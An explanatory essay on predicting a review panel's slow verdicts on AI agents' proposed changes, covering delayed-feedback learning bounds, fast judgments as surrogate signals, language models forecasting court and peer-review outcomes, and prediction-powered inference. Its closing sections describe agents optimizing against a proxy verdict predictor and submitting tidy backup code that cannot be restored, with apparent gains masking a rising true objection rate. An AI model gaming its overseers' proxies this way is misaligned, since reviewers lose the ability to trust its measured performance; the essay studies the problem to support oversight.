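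If the results of too many reviews stay unseen, learning becomes impossible. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) proves this with an example that carries over to the two configurations. Suppose the panel never finishes 10% of its reviews for either configuration, and the finished reviews look the same for both. The unfinished reviews would all have ended in approval for one configuration and in objection for the other, but the learner can't tell which is which, however much data it collects. Over 24,000 changes, any learner can expect at least 1,200 avoidable objectionable changes in one of the two possible cases, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of changes.

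Han's algorithm works if, for each worse option, the share of verdicts still missing eventually falls below the gap between that option and the best one. It works even if no verdicts on the best option ever arrive. The algorithm counts every missing verdict as favorable. Counting them this way made the company underestimate its objection rate, but it is safe here because the algorithm uses the result only as an upper limit on how good an option could be.

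### When anything can change

A fixed pattern is a strong assumption. *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (2022) simulated delays averaging about 1,000 steps. In a stable environment, the delays made no significant difference to the average reward after roughly 10,000 steps, but in a seasonal environment they significantly affected total reward.

The most cautious alternative is to assume that an adversary chooses every outcome and every delay. Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, analyzed online gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights slightly to reduce the error when each label arrives, however late. They prove that its regret grows no faster than √D, where D is the sum of all delays, counting immediate feedback as a delay of 1. The proof allows any pattern of delays, but it requires a bounded range of weights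 and convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minimum) with bounded slopes.

Over two years the company's agents make 24,000 decisions:

- With immediate verdicts, D is 24,000 and √D is about 155.
- With 2,000 decisions before each verdict, D is 24,000 × 2,000, or 48 million, and √D is about 6,900.

These figures leave out constant factors, so they don't forecast how many objections the company will miss. But the order of growth is about 45 times larger. Ryabchenko and colleagues note that matching lower bounds exist, so no algorithm facing an adversary can improve on the square root of the summed delays by more than a constant factor.

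Writing 6,900 as 2,000 × √12 makes the reason easier to see. Joulani and colleagues describe a worst case in which the outcomes change only once per delay. The learner then makes about 2,000 predictions about each new situation before the first verdict on that situation arrives. Two years contain only twelve such situations, so the learner has twelve chances to learn, and each mistake counts about 2,000 times.

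One optimal method for this worst case runs about 2,000 separate learners in rotation. Each learner handles about 12 of the 24,000 changes and receives the verdict on each one before its next turn. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) still suggests this method for late labels if the delay has a known upper limit. Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, observe that it needs a lot of computation and performs poorly in practice. The poor performance is probably because no learner benefits from what the others have seen.

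More agents would not help the company learn faster in this worst case. Average regret is of order √(delay/number of decisions), with the delay also measured in decisions. For a two-month delay and a two-year run, this is √(2/24), or about 29%, regardless of how many decisions the company makes each month. With ten times as many changes, the company would get ten times as many verdicts, but its average regret would be the same and its total regret would be ten times as large.

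When labels arrive without delay, squared error lowers the growth of regret from √T to ln T, where T is the number of decisions, because its curve gets steeper away from the minimum. For 24,000 decisions, ln T is about 10. With delay, Qiu and colleagues prove a bound whose main term is the smaller of √D and the product of ln T and the largest number of outstanding labels. For the company, that product is about 20,000, which is larger than √D, so the guarantee is no better than before. The product would become the smaller quantity only after about 320,000 decisions, or 27 years. This bound applies to a learner that chooses a probability directly. For a linear model, the corresponding term also grows with the number of weights.

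A few extremely late verdicts are less of a problem. Ryabchenko and colleagues include a rule for skipping them, which replaces √D in the bound with the number of verdicts skipped plus the square root of the total delay of the rest. Suppose 100 of 24,000 verdicts never arrive and the rest arrive ten decisions late. Skipping the 100 roughly halves the bound, from 1,200 to 590. Skipping would do little for a company where every verdict is 2,000 decisions late.

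### Delays that grow without limit

The square-root bound becomes useless if the summed delays grow as fast as the square of the number of decisions. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied such cases in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They wanted to learn from smaller computations how to predict the results of ones too large to run, and larger computations take longer to check. A review panel would face similarly growing delays if agents' proposals kept getting harder to judge.

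The main example is a series of fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and the k-th coin 10^(k−1) times. They find out how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it.

The optimal forecaster always gives heads a 50% chance, for a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A second forecaster, the "gambler", always gives heads a 100% chance. Its error is 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, so it expects 0.5 per prediction. Yet its record often looks better, as in this possible series of flips:

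| Coin | Result | Predictions so far | Total error, optimal forecaster | Total error, gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | Heads | 11 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 3 | Tails | 111 | 27.75 | 101 |
| 4 | Heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 101 |
| 5 | Tails | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,101 |

The latest coin always accounts for at least 90% of the predictions so far, so its flip alone determines who is ahead. Whenever that coin lands heads, the gambler's average error is at most 0.10, no matter how badly the gambler did before.

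If a second gambler always predicts tails, then after every coin one of the two gamblers has an average error of at most 0.10. No forecaster can expect an average error below 0.25, because the coins are fair and their results can't be known in advance. Average regret is the forecaster's average error minus the best rival's, so even for the optimal forecaster its expected value is at least 0.15 after every coin and never goes to zero.

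Giving later predictions less weight can remove the gamblers' advantage, but engineers would have to know how fast the delays grow before they could choose the weights. Weighting the n-th prediction in proportion to 1/n works here because it gives each coin roughly equal influence. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the same problem returns if the k-th coin appears 10^(10^k) times.

### Scoring forecasters on a few separate cases

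The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues propose, EvOp, compares each pair of forecasters on a small selection of cases:

1. Find a case on which the two predictions differ by more than a set amount.
2. Wait for that case's label, and ignore all disagreements in the meantime.
3. Once the label has arrived, find the next disagreement and repeat.
4. Compare the two forecasters' losses on the selected cases only.

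EvOp then copies the forecaster whose worst comparison is best, after small adjustments to the scores that the proof needs. In the coin example, it uses at most one prediction per coin. The gambler's error on those predictions averages 0.5, against 0.25 for the optimal forecaster, so after 20 coins the gambler's expected deficit is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. However, it takes more than 10^19 predictions to get through 20 coins.

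Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if EvOp's pool contains an optimal forecaster for a series of cases, EvOp's performance on that series converges to that forecaster's. The proof requires that every case this forecaster predicts eventually gets a label. If no forecaster in the pool is optimal, the proof doesn't guarantee that EvOp will find the best one.

Garrabrant and colleagues' bound on the speed of convergence depends on how long each test takes. With a constant delay of 2,000 predictions and frequent disagreements, 20 tests take about 40,000 predictions, or a little over three years at the company. If the label for prediction n may not arrive until prediction 10n, each test can multiply the elapsed time by ten, and 20 tests can take 10^20 predictions. They write that calling such bounds weak is an understatement, and that EvOp is not a practical algorithm.

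### How many independent verdicts the company has

By EvOp's rule, the company would get about twelve tests in two years from its 24,000 changes, which is too few for most purposes. Suppose one predictor correctly gives some kind of change a 10% chance of an objection and another gives it 20%. The first predictor's squared error is lower by 0.01 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.06 per case. The expected total difference reaches twice its standard deviation after 144 independent tests, which would take 24 years at one test every two months. If all the verdicts were independent, less than five days of changes would be enough.

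EvOp is so slow because it assumes nothing about which pending cases are related. The company can do better if it knows something about that. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent verdicts when N verdicts fall into groups of m similar cases:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same group. If 1,000 verdicts form 20 groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 39 independent verdicts. The standard error of a 10% objection rate is then 4.8 percentage points instead of 0.9. If the panel decides each group as a single question, so that ρ is 1, the effective number is only 20.

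Overconfident predictors benefit when many verdicts depend on the same question. Suppose that every two months the agents propose 2,000 changes that all raise one new question, and that the panel has a 10% chance of objecting to the whole batch. A predictor that puts the chance of objection at 0% will have a better record than one that correctly puts it at 10%, until the panel first rejects a batch. The chance that the panel approves twelve batches in a row is 0.9^12, or 28%, so after two years and 24,000 verdicts the company has a 28% chance of preferring the overconfident predictor. If the 24,000 verdicts were independent, that chance would be practically zero.

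The engineers can still average the error over all cases, since every case matters. But they should calculate the uncertainty from the number of groups. For example, they can repeatedly draw whole groups at random and check how much the comparison changes. If review time is short, they will usually learn more from verdicts on new kinds of change than from another fifty on backup retention.

### Assumptions that a review panel breaks

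The company's situation is rarely as bad as the adversarial bounds allow, because no adversary picks the changes. The stochastic results don't fit it either, because agents' proposals come in bursts of similar cases and the panel's standards shift, so the outcomes are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. Objections may take longer than approvals, and some changes never get a review.

The predictor can also influence the delays. If the panel reviews flagged changes first, changes with low predictions get a late verdict or none. Joulani and colleagues' adversarial bound assumes that delays don't depend on the predictions. Their stochastic bound allows delays to depend on the option chosen, but not on the outcome. A modern predictor is also likely to be a neural network. The gradient-descent guarantee doesn't cover its training, because the loss is not convex in the network's weights.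 The guarantee could still apply to a simpler step, such as learning how to weight the predictions of several fixed networks.

Even a guarantee that applies may be of little use if the panel changes its mind. Suppose the panel approves every change of a certain kind for one year, then objects to every such change the next year. If both years have the same number of these changes, the best fixed prediction is 50%. A learner that always predicts 50% therefore has zero regret, although it has learned nothing about either year.

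These bounds assume that a learner gets no evidence about a case until its label arrives. A panel could provide evidence much earlier, for instance by asking each reviewer for a quick judgment on the first day.

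## Quick judgments as evidence about slow ones

On the day an agent proposes a change, a member of the panel could look at it for two minutes and say whether the full panel is likely to object. This quick judgment takes 1/150 as long as a five-hour review and arrives about two months earlier. Engineers can use it as side information, a noisy label or a surrogate outcome, each requiring stronger assumptions than the one before.

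A fast judgment used as side information is an extra input to the predictor. The predictor learns how much weight to give it from older cases that have both a fast judgment and a verdict, and can learn to ignore it if it doesn't help. A fast judgment used as a noisy label replaces the verdict in the training data. This is tolerable if the fast reviewers' mistakes are rare and unsystematic, but if they always overlook the same fault, the predictor will learn to overlook it too. A fast judgment used as a surrogate outcome replaces the verdict in a decision, as when a company compares two versions of its agents by fast judgments alone.

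The assumptions matter, for example, when a student is choosing video lectures. Evans and colleagues point out that anyone can tell within seconds that a lecture is inaudible, and a careful reviewer will agree. But a lecture can seem useful at first and still contain errors that only someone who tracks down its sources will find.

### When an early signal can replace the verdict

Medical researchers would like to judge a cancer drug by whether tumors shrink, because waiting to see how long patients live takes years. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when such a substitution is valid. Let A be the treatment, E the early signal and Y the final outcome. The central requirement is that

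P(Y = 1 given E and A) = P(Y = 1 given E).

Once we know the early signal, also knowing the treatment must not help us predict the outcome. A strong correlation between the signal and the outcome is not enough.

Suppose the company is considering a new version of its agents. With the old version, 20% of changes worry fast reviewers. The panel objects to 30% of the worrying changes and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. With the new version, only 10% of changes worry fast reviewers. If Prentice's criterion holds, the new objection rate will be 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 5%, or 7.5%, and the company can switch without waiting two months for verdicts.

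The criterion would hold if the new version only made fewer visible mistakes, such as leaving out tests. It would fail if the new version also wrote backup code that looks tidy but makes copies that cannot be restored. Nobody would notice that in two minutes, and the panel would find it only by trying to restore the data. If the panel objects to 15% of the changes that looked harmless, the true objection rate is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 15%, or 16.5%. Switching on the basis of the fast judgments would then have made the agents much worse.

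In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early signals into a "surrogate index", the long-term outcome predicted from those signals. Researchers fit the index on older data that include the long-term outcome, then apply it to a new experiment that has only the early signals. In a California job-training program, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years.

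The company's index could include test results and customer complaints from the first week alongside fast judgments. Adding signals makes the criterion more plausible, because more kinds of fault will show up early in at least one of them. But the link between signals and verdicts must also be the same in the old data and the new, and it won't be if the panel has changed its standards. Training agents to win quick approval would also weaken the link. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, slides from a 2017 workshop, Evans warns that quick signals and slow judgments ultimately diverge under such pressure. The only direct check is to get full verdicts on some of the new version's changes.

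A similar condition determines whether early signals help a learner that is waiting for late feedback. In Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, a learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions, immediately sees one of S possible signals, and finds out its loss d rounds later. The loss depends on the action only through the signal. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds grows as follows:

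| Link between signals and losses | Regret |
|---|---|
| Can change arbitrarily | √((K + d)T) |
| Stays fixed | √((K + min(S, d))T) |

Signals help if the link between signals and outcomes is fixed and the number of signals is smaller than the delay. If that link is arbitrary, the rate is the same as with no signals. Whether the link between actions and signals is stable makes no difference. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) illustrates this with book recommendations. A book's popularity changes, so the chance that a user downloads it changes too, but the chance that a user who downloads it goes on to read it stays the same. The company's agents could also start working differently without making fast judgments useless, as long as a worrying change is still as likely to draw an objection.

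Esposito and colleagues' algorithm waits for real losses until it has about d of them for a given signal. After that, whenever the signal appears, it immediately uses a cautious estimate of the average loss. If fast reviewers used a five-point scale (S = 5) and verdicts arrived 2,000 changes late (d = 2,000), the total delay would be at most 2Sd², or 40 million, however long the company ran the algorithm. Without signals, the total would be 48 million after two years and 480 million after twenty, so the guaranteed reduction is small for the first two years and large later.

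This makes it hard to choose how detailed the signals should be. A detailed early report is more likely than a five-point score to satisfy Prentice's criterion, but if a learner treats every distinct report as a separate signal, S soon exceeds d and the advantage disappears.

### Fermi questions and political claims

Evans and colleagues collected fast and slow judgments from the same people on two tasks, to test whether the fast ones help predict the slow ones. In Fermi Comparisons, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another without looking anything up. One question was whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Another involved multiplying the population of Moscow by the angle between a clock's hands at 1:45. In Politifact Truth, people judged statements by American politicians and journalists that fact-checkers at PolitiFact had already ruled on, and they could search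 the web.

Participants gave a probability that the statement was true, and could revise it twice as they got more time.

| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast judgment | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Medium judgment | 60 seconds more | 90 seconds more |
| Slow judgment | 180 seconds more | 360 seconds more |
| Participants | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |

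The models had to predict the slow probability that a particular person would give, which could differ from the right answer. To imitate a project that could collect few slow judgments, the researchers hid, or masked, many judgments during training. Light masking removed the slow judgment for 90% of person-question pairs, and for 60% it removed the medium judgment too. Heavy masking removed the slow judgment for 97% of pairs and the medium one for 90%.

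The table gives the lowest mean squared error that any of the ordinary models achieved.

| | No masking | Light masking | Heavy masking | Always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| Politifact | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.137 |

On Fermi questions, models trained with 3% of the slow labels kept about two-thirds of the improvement over always predicting 50%. However, the scores of 0.098 and 0.112 come from different algorithms. The first is a regression that pools everyone's answers to a question without using who gave them, and the second is a film recommendation method based on patterns in a table of people and items. On Politifact, there was little improvement over always predicting 50% to begin with.

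The researchers also tested two models that were given the right answers. One predicted that everyone would give the right answer with full confidence. Its error was 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact, far worse than always predicting 50%, because people hedge and make mistakes. The other predicted the average response to true statements or to false ones, whichever applied. Its error was 0.111 on Fermi and 0.112 on Politifact. On Politifact, it beat all the ordinary models, so a system with more knowledge of the world should have been able to do better than they did.

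Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the idea. The slow judgments were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, and people could stop before their time ran out. Differences in skill between participants were hard to tell from noise, since the typical participant answered only five questions, and the best two-thirds may not have differed in skill. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms also could not learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. The language models they tried overfitted the small training set.

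They suggested choosing tasks that need more research and where additional work keeps helping, collecting more answers per person, and perhaps using millions of questions with mostly fast judgments. An earlier pilot with different time limits suggests that extra time does not always help. In Evans's slides, average accuracy on political claims rose from 56% for the quickest judgments to 65% for the slowest, but squared error also tended to rise because people became more confident than their accuracy justified.

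Another limitation is that the researchers drew the test judgments at random from the whole dataset, so the same people and questions also appeared in training. A model could predict one person's slow answer from other people's slow answers to the same question. For about a fifth of the test judgments, it also had the same person's fast answer. Ought wanted predictions that stay calibrated on cases unlike any seen before, but this study tested only whether models could predict missing judgments for people and questions already in the data. When a review panel gets a new change, there are no earlier verdicts on it to predict from. A five-hour review also differs much more from a two-minute glance than four minutes of thought does from 15 seconds.

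### How well current models predict expert verdicts

Language models can now read the case itself, which removes one obstacle in the 2018 study. Researchers have tested them on court rulings, peer review and fact-checks. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on US Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the next term. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models on about 25,000 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) checked a GPT-based classifier against 2,159 PolitiFact rulings.

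| Verdict | Model's accuracy | Simple rule | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court justices' votes | 74% | 65% (always "reverse") | 81% |
| Supreme Court cases | 82% | 73% (always "reverse") | 76% |
| ICLR decisions | 68% | 61% (length, number of figures and similar features) | not tested |
| PolitiFact rulings, true or false | 89% | 91% (always "false") | not tested |

For PolitiFact, accuracy is again a poor measure because only 9% of the claims were rated true or mostly true. The classifier correctly classified 52% of those claims and 92% of the false and mostly false ones.

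The Supreme Court result is more impressive, but the test term had fewer than 60 cases. The model's lead over human forecasters was three or four cases, and the margin of error on its 82% accuracy is about 10 percentage points either way. But the comparison favored the humans, who could read commentary and wait until just before each decision, while the model had to predict when oral argument ended. Its probabilities for individual votes had an average squared error of 0.17, compared with about 0.23 for always giving a 65% chance of reversal.

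The justices' questions at oral argument are an early signal from the overseer, because they come well before the ruling. When Stiglitz trained a model without the argument data, accuracy fell substantially. The questions of Justices Jackson and Sotomayor helped a great deal, while those of Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett hardly helped. A company could likewise find that only some reviewers' first questions are worth recording.

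No predictor could reach 100% on ICLR decisions, because they are partly random. When another conference had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. From that experiment, Konan and colleagues estimate a ceiling of roughly 80% on their balanced test. Their model reached 68%, compared with 65.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best general-purpose model in their comparison.

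The model was most accurate on the papers that reviewers rated lowest or highest, and near chance on those in the middle. Its confidence partly tracked its accuracy. It was at least 70% confident about only a third of the ICLR papers, and it was right about nearly 80% of those. A company could use such a model to set aside clear cases, but it would help little with borderline ones.

Predictors can also succeed by learning the judges' habits and very little about the cases. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every argued case of the Supreme Court's 2025 term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment. They predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically charged cases that the Court settled on narrow technical grounds.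 A predictor that had learned only how strict each panel member usually is would fail in the same way on cases that broke the pattern.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found a similar gap in finance and accounting. With a simple prompt, the models' scores for originality and significance carried no information about a paper's contribution, the quality that editors say decides publication. Giving models the full paper instead of the abstract may not solve the problem. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), doing so raised their stated confidence more than their accuracy.

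### Answers that leak into the test

A test on past verdicts measures prediction only if the model cannot look the answers up. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 could reproduce PolitiFact's rulings on its six-point scale. The models were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common rulings equal weight. Without help, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. The best score rose to 0.90 when models were given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but each summary ended with the verdict. These results show that models can find and copy a ruling, which doesn't help them predict the panel's verdict on a change it has not yet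 judged.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, separated what a model remembers from the evidence it finds. They asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to judge 2,554 claims without evidence, then asked again with the names of people, places and organizations masked. The share of true claims it judged true fell from 42% to 13%, while overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a claim about a country's vaccine can't be judged without knowing the country. But a control model whose training data predated the outcomes moved in the opposite direction, which suggests that the drop was partly due to memory.

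They then added material published after each claim to the evidence published before it, which raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%. They attribute about half of that gain to hindsight and the rest to having more evidence.

Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent leaks. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a model that had to forecast a disability case as of June 4, 2018. Despite a reminder of the date, it listed a court petition from October 2018 as evidence. Removing leaks from the training data works better. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found that models trained on British employment tribunal decisions relied on passages that revealed the outcome. Models trained without such passages did almost as well, so they could learn from the rest of the text.

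The Supreme Court and ICLR studies had better safeguards against this, with some gaps. Stiglitz kept the test term out of training and excluded information about when the Court decided each case, but extracted features from the filings with frontier language models whose training data may have included the rulings. Konan and colleagues removed authors' names and formatting that distinguishes accepted papers. They found that GPT-5.5 recognized many of the test papers but was no better than chance at recalling the decisions. However, they used versions of the papers that authors could revise after reading their reviews, so the models had some evidence that was unavailable at submission.

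The cleanest test collects predictions before the verdicts exist. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports such a test, in which twenty current models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027 in November 2026, while the conference was still deliberating. Guo measured how well each model's ranking agreed with the average rating of two human reviewers, and compared this with a third human's agreement on the same papers.

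| Model | Papers | Model's correlation | Third human's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The models did better than the third reviewer, although the 95% intervals for the differences narrowly include zero. These are initial reviews, and the final decisions may differ. Guo has registered tests against those decisions for December 16, 2026.

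The same models were much less reliable at deciding how good a paper must be to accept. On the main sample, Claude Opus 4.6 favored accepting 82% of papers, Opus 5.5, released seven months later, favored 12%, and human reviewers favored 31%. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 favored 92% and Opus 5.5 favored 12%. But the two versions ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a further set of 57. A company could use either version to choose which changes its panel should review first, but a threshold set for one would be badly wrong for the other.

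The verdicts also drift over time, which adds to the drift in the models. Konan and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply between the 2025 and 2026 conferences for every kind of model they tested, and that models trained only on papers up to 2025 did poorly on papers from 2026.

### Correcting many cheap judgments with a few verdicts

A biased judge can still be useful if the company measures the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large number of cheap predictions with a small random sample of true labels. For an average, such as the objection rate, the method is simple:

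estimate = average prediction on the unlabeled cases − average of (prediction − label) on the labeled cases.

The second term, called the rectifier, measures how far the predictions are too high or too low, and subtracting it removes the bias.

Suppose fast reviewers give a yes-or-no answer on all 1,000 changes in a month, and the panel fully reviews 100 of them, chosen at random. The fast reviewers object to 144 of the other 900 changes, or 16%. Among the 100 changes the panel reviews, the fast reviewers object to 20 and the panel objects to 12, including 10 that both object to. The rectifier is 20% − 12%, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 16% − 8%, or 8%.

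This estimate is unbiased, but in this example it is less precise than the audits alone. The fast reviewers disagreed with the panel on 12 of the 100 audited changes, so the correction adds more noise than the fast judgments remove. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the predictions an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = λ × (average prediction on the unlabeled cases) + average of (label − λ × prediction) on the labeled cases.

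With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the audits, and with λ = 1, it is the same as in the original method. With λ = 0.5, the company's estimate is 0.5 × 16% + (12% − 0.5 × 20%), or 10%.

| Method | Estimated objection rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fast judgments alone | 16% | 1.2 points, plus an unknown bias |
| Audits alone | 12% | 3.2 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 8% | 3.6 points |
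| Half weight (λ = 0.5) | 10% | 2.7 points |

The panel would need about 144 audits to get a standard error of 2.7 points from audits alone. The fast judgments take 33 hours and replace 220 hours of the panel's work. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, so the engineers could choose λ from an earlier month's data. With a suitable λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the audits alone.

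Unlike a surrogate outcome, the corrected estimate does not depend on Prentice's criterion. If the new agents write backups that cannot be restored, the fast reviewers will miss the fault in both audited and unaudited changes. The panel will find it in some of the audited ones, and the rectifier will raise the estimate accordingly. Fast judgments that carry no information about the fault cannot reduce the uncertainty about it, but they do not keep it out of the estimate.

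The method requires the audited changes to be a random sample from the same population as the rest, or to have been selected with known probabilities so that engineers can weight them. If a trained model supplies the predictions, it must not have been trained on the audited cases. The correction works for averages, medians, regression coefficients and other quantities that describe a whole population, but not for single cases. For example, it can show that the panel would object to about 100 of 1,000 changes, but not which ones.

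The correction is also delayed, because it depends on the panel's verdicts. Combining today's fast judgments with a rectifier from two months ago gives an unbiased estimate only if the fast reviewers' average error has stayed the same. If the fast reviewer is a language model, switching to a new version can change that error overnight. On Guo's main sample, the rectifier would add about 51 percentage points to Claude Opus 4.6's acceptance rate and subtract about 19 from Opus 5.5's. The company could recalculate the rectifier on the day of the switch by having the new version judge changes the panel has already decided, provided those verdicts were not in the new version's training data. It would still have to wait for new verdicts to find out whether the panel's judgments had changed as well.

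## Training a system on predicted verdicts

So far the verdict predictor has scored changes that the agents would have proposed anyway. If it predicts only a 1% chance that the panel will object to one bad change, the company makes one mistake. The company could also use the predictor to train the agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever received a high score. The score would then be a proxy reward, a learned estimate used in place of the panel's verdict. When an agent happens to propose a kind of change that the predictor overrates, training makes it propose more changes of that kind.

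Even a mild form of this, which changes nothing inside the agents, shows how it works. Suppose an agent writes several drafts of each change and submits the one with the lowest predicted chance of an objection. The drafts are of three kinds:

| Kind of draft | Share of drafts | Predicted chance of an objection | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 12% | 12% |
| Well tested | 30% | 4% | 4% |
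| Tidy backup code whose copies cannot be restored | 1% | 1% | 60% |

The predictor is exactly right for 99% of drafts. When the agent writes only one draft and submits it, the predicted objection rate is 9.5% and the true rate is 10.1%, a gap too small to notice in a month of verdicts. The gap grows as the agent chooses among more drafts.

| Drafts per change | Broken backups among submitted changes | Predicted objection rate | True objection rate |
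|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 4% | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| 16 | 15% | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| 64 | 47% | 2.6% | 30.6% |

Choosing among four drafts helps, because the agent usually finds a well-tested one. Choosing among 16 gives worse results than no selection, even though the predicted rate is still falling. Broken backups are rare, but they score better than anything else, so the agent submits one whenever it finds one.

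If verdicts take 60 days, the agents will propose 2,000 changes before the first relevant verdict arrives. With 64 drafts per change, the company expects about 52 objections to those changes and will get about 610. Until the verdicts arrive, the agents will appear to have improved on every measure the company can see. The shifts described earlier arose for reasons unrelated to the predictor's mistakes, but this one is toward changes that the predictor misjudges. The company can't detect the problem from old audits either, because they measured the predictor's average error on a mix of changes that the agents no longer propose.

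### What over-optimization looks like

Over-optimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. To measure this without paying for huge numbers of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labelers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained smaller proxy models on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the proxies. As optimization continued, the large model's score for the language models' answers rose and then fell.

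They plotted this against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized system's outputs have moved from the original distribution. It is zero for an unchanged system. For choosing the best of n drafts it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for four drafts and 3.2 for 64. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain closely followed

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

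Here α reflects the initial benefit and β how quickly the proxy's faults reduce it. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Part of the shortfall is ordinary noise. If true quality X and the proxy's error Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is the proxy's gain multiplied by

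Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real, and true quality never falls as the proxy score rises. When true quality does fall, Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

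Training a proxy on four times as many comparisons reduced the problem substantially, but training it four times over on the same comparisons brought no improvement. A company waiting for verdicts therefore cannot expect to make up for the missing ones by training longer on those it already has.

### Refreshing the grader

The obvious remedy is to stop training before the proxy fails, get new verdicts on what the system now produces, and retrain the proxy. Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks that have no answer key (*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, 2026). In one, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and had to plan the best first experiment.

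A stronger model stood in for the human expert: Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each output and gave it a score out of 100. The proxy grader was built from the same model as the system in training, so it was much weaker than the expert. The loop had four steps:

1. Train the system to score well with the proxy grader.
2. Stop after a set number of steps, or when the expert's scores begin to fall.
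3. Have the expert grade fresh outputs from the system as it now is.
4. Update the proxy grader with those critiques and scores, and resume training.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton also trained each system directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. This raised the scores the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The other methods needed fewer expert-graded outputs. The table shows how many times fewer, and how much of the gain each method recovered.

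| Proxy grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never refreshed | 8% | 39% |
| Refreshed by rewriting its instructions | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Refreshed by fine-tuning, smaller batches | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Refreshed by fine-tuning, larger batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The figures of 8% and 39% make the unrefreshed grader look better than it would be in practice, because Ye and Benton had the expert check the system every 50 to 100 training steps and used the last version before its scores fell. Over-optimization began within a few hundred steps, so a company without timely expert checks would probably keep training after the scores had peaked.

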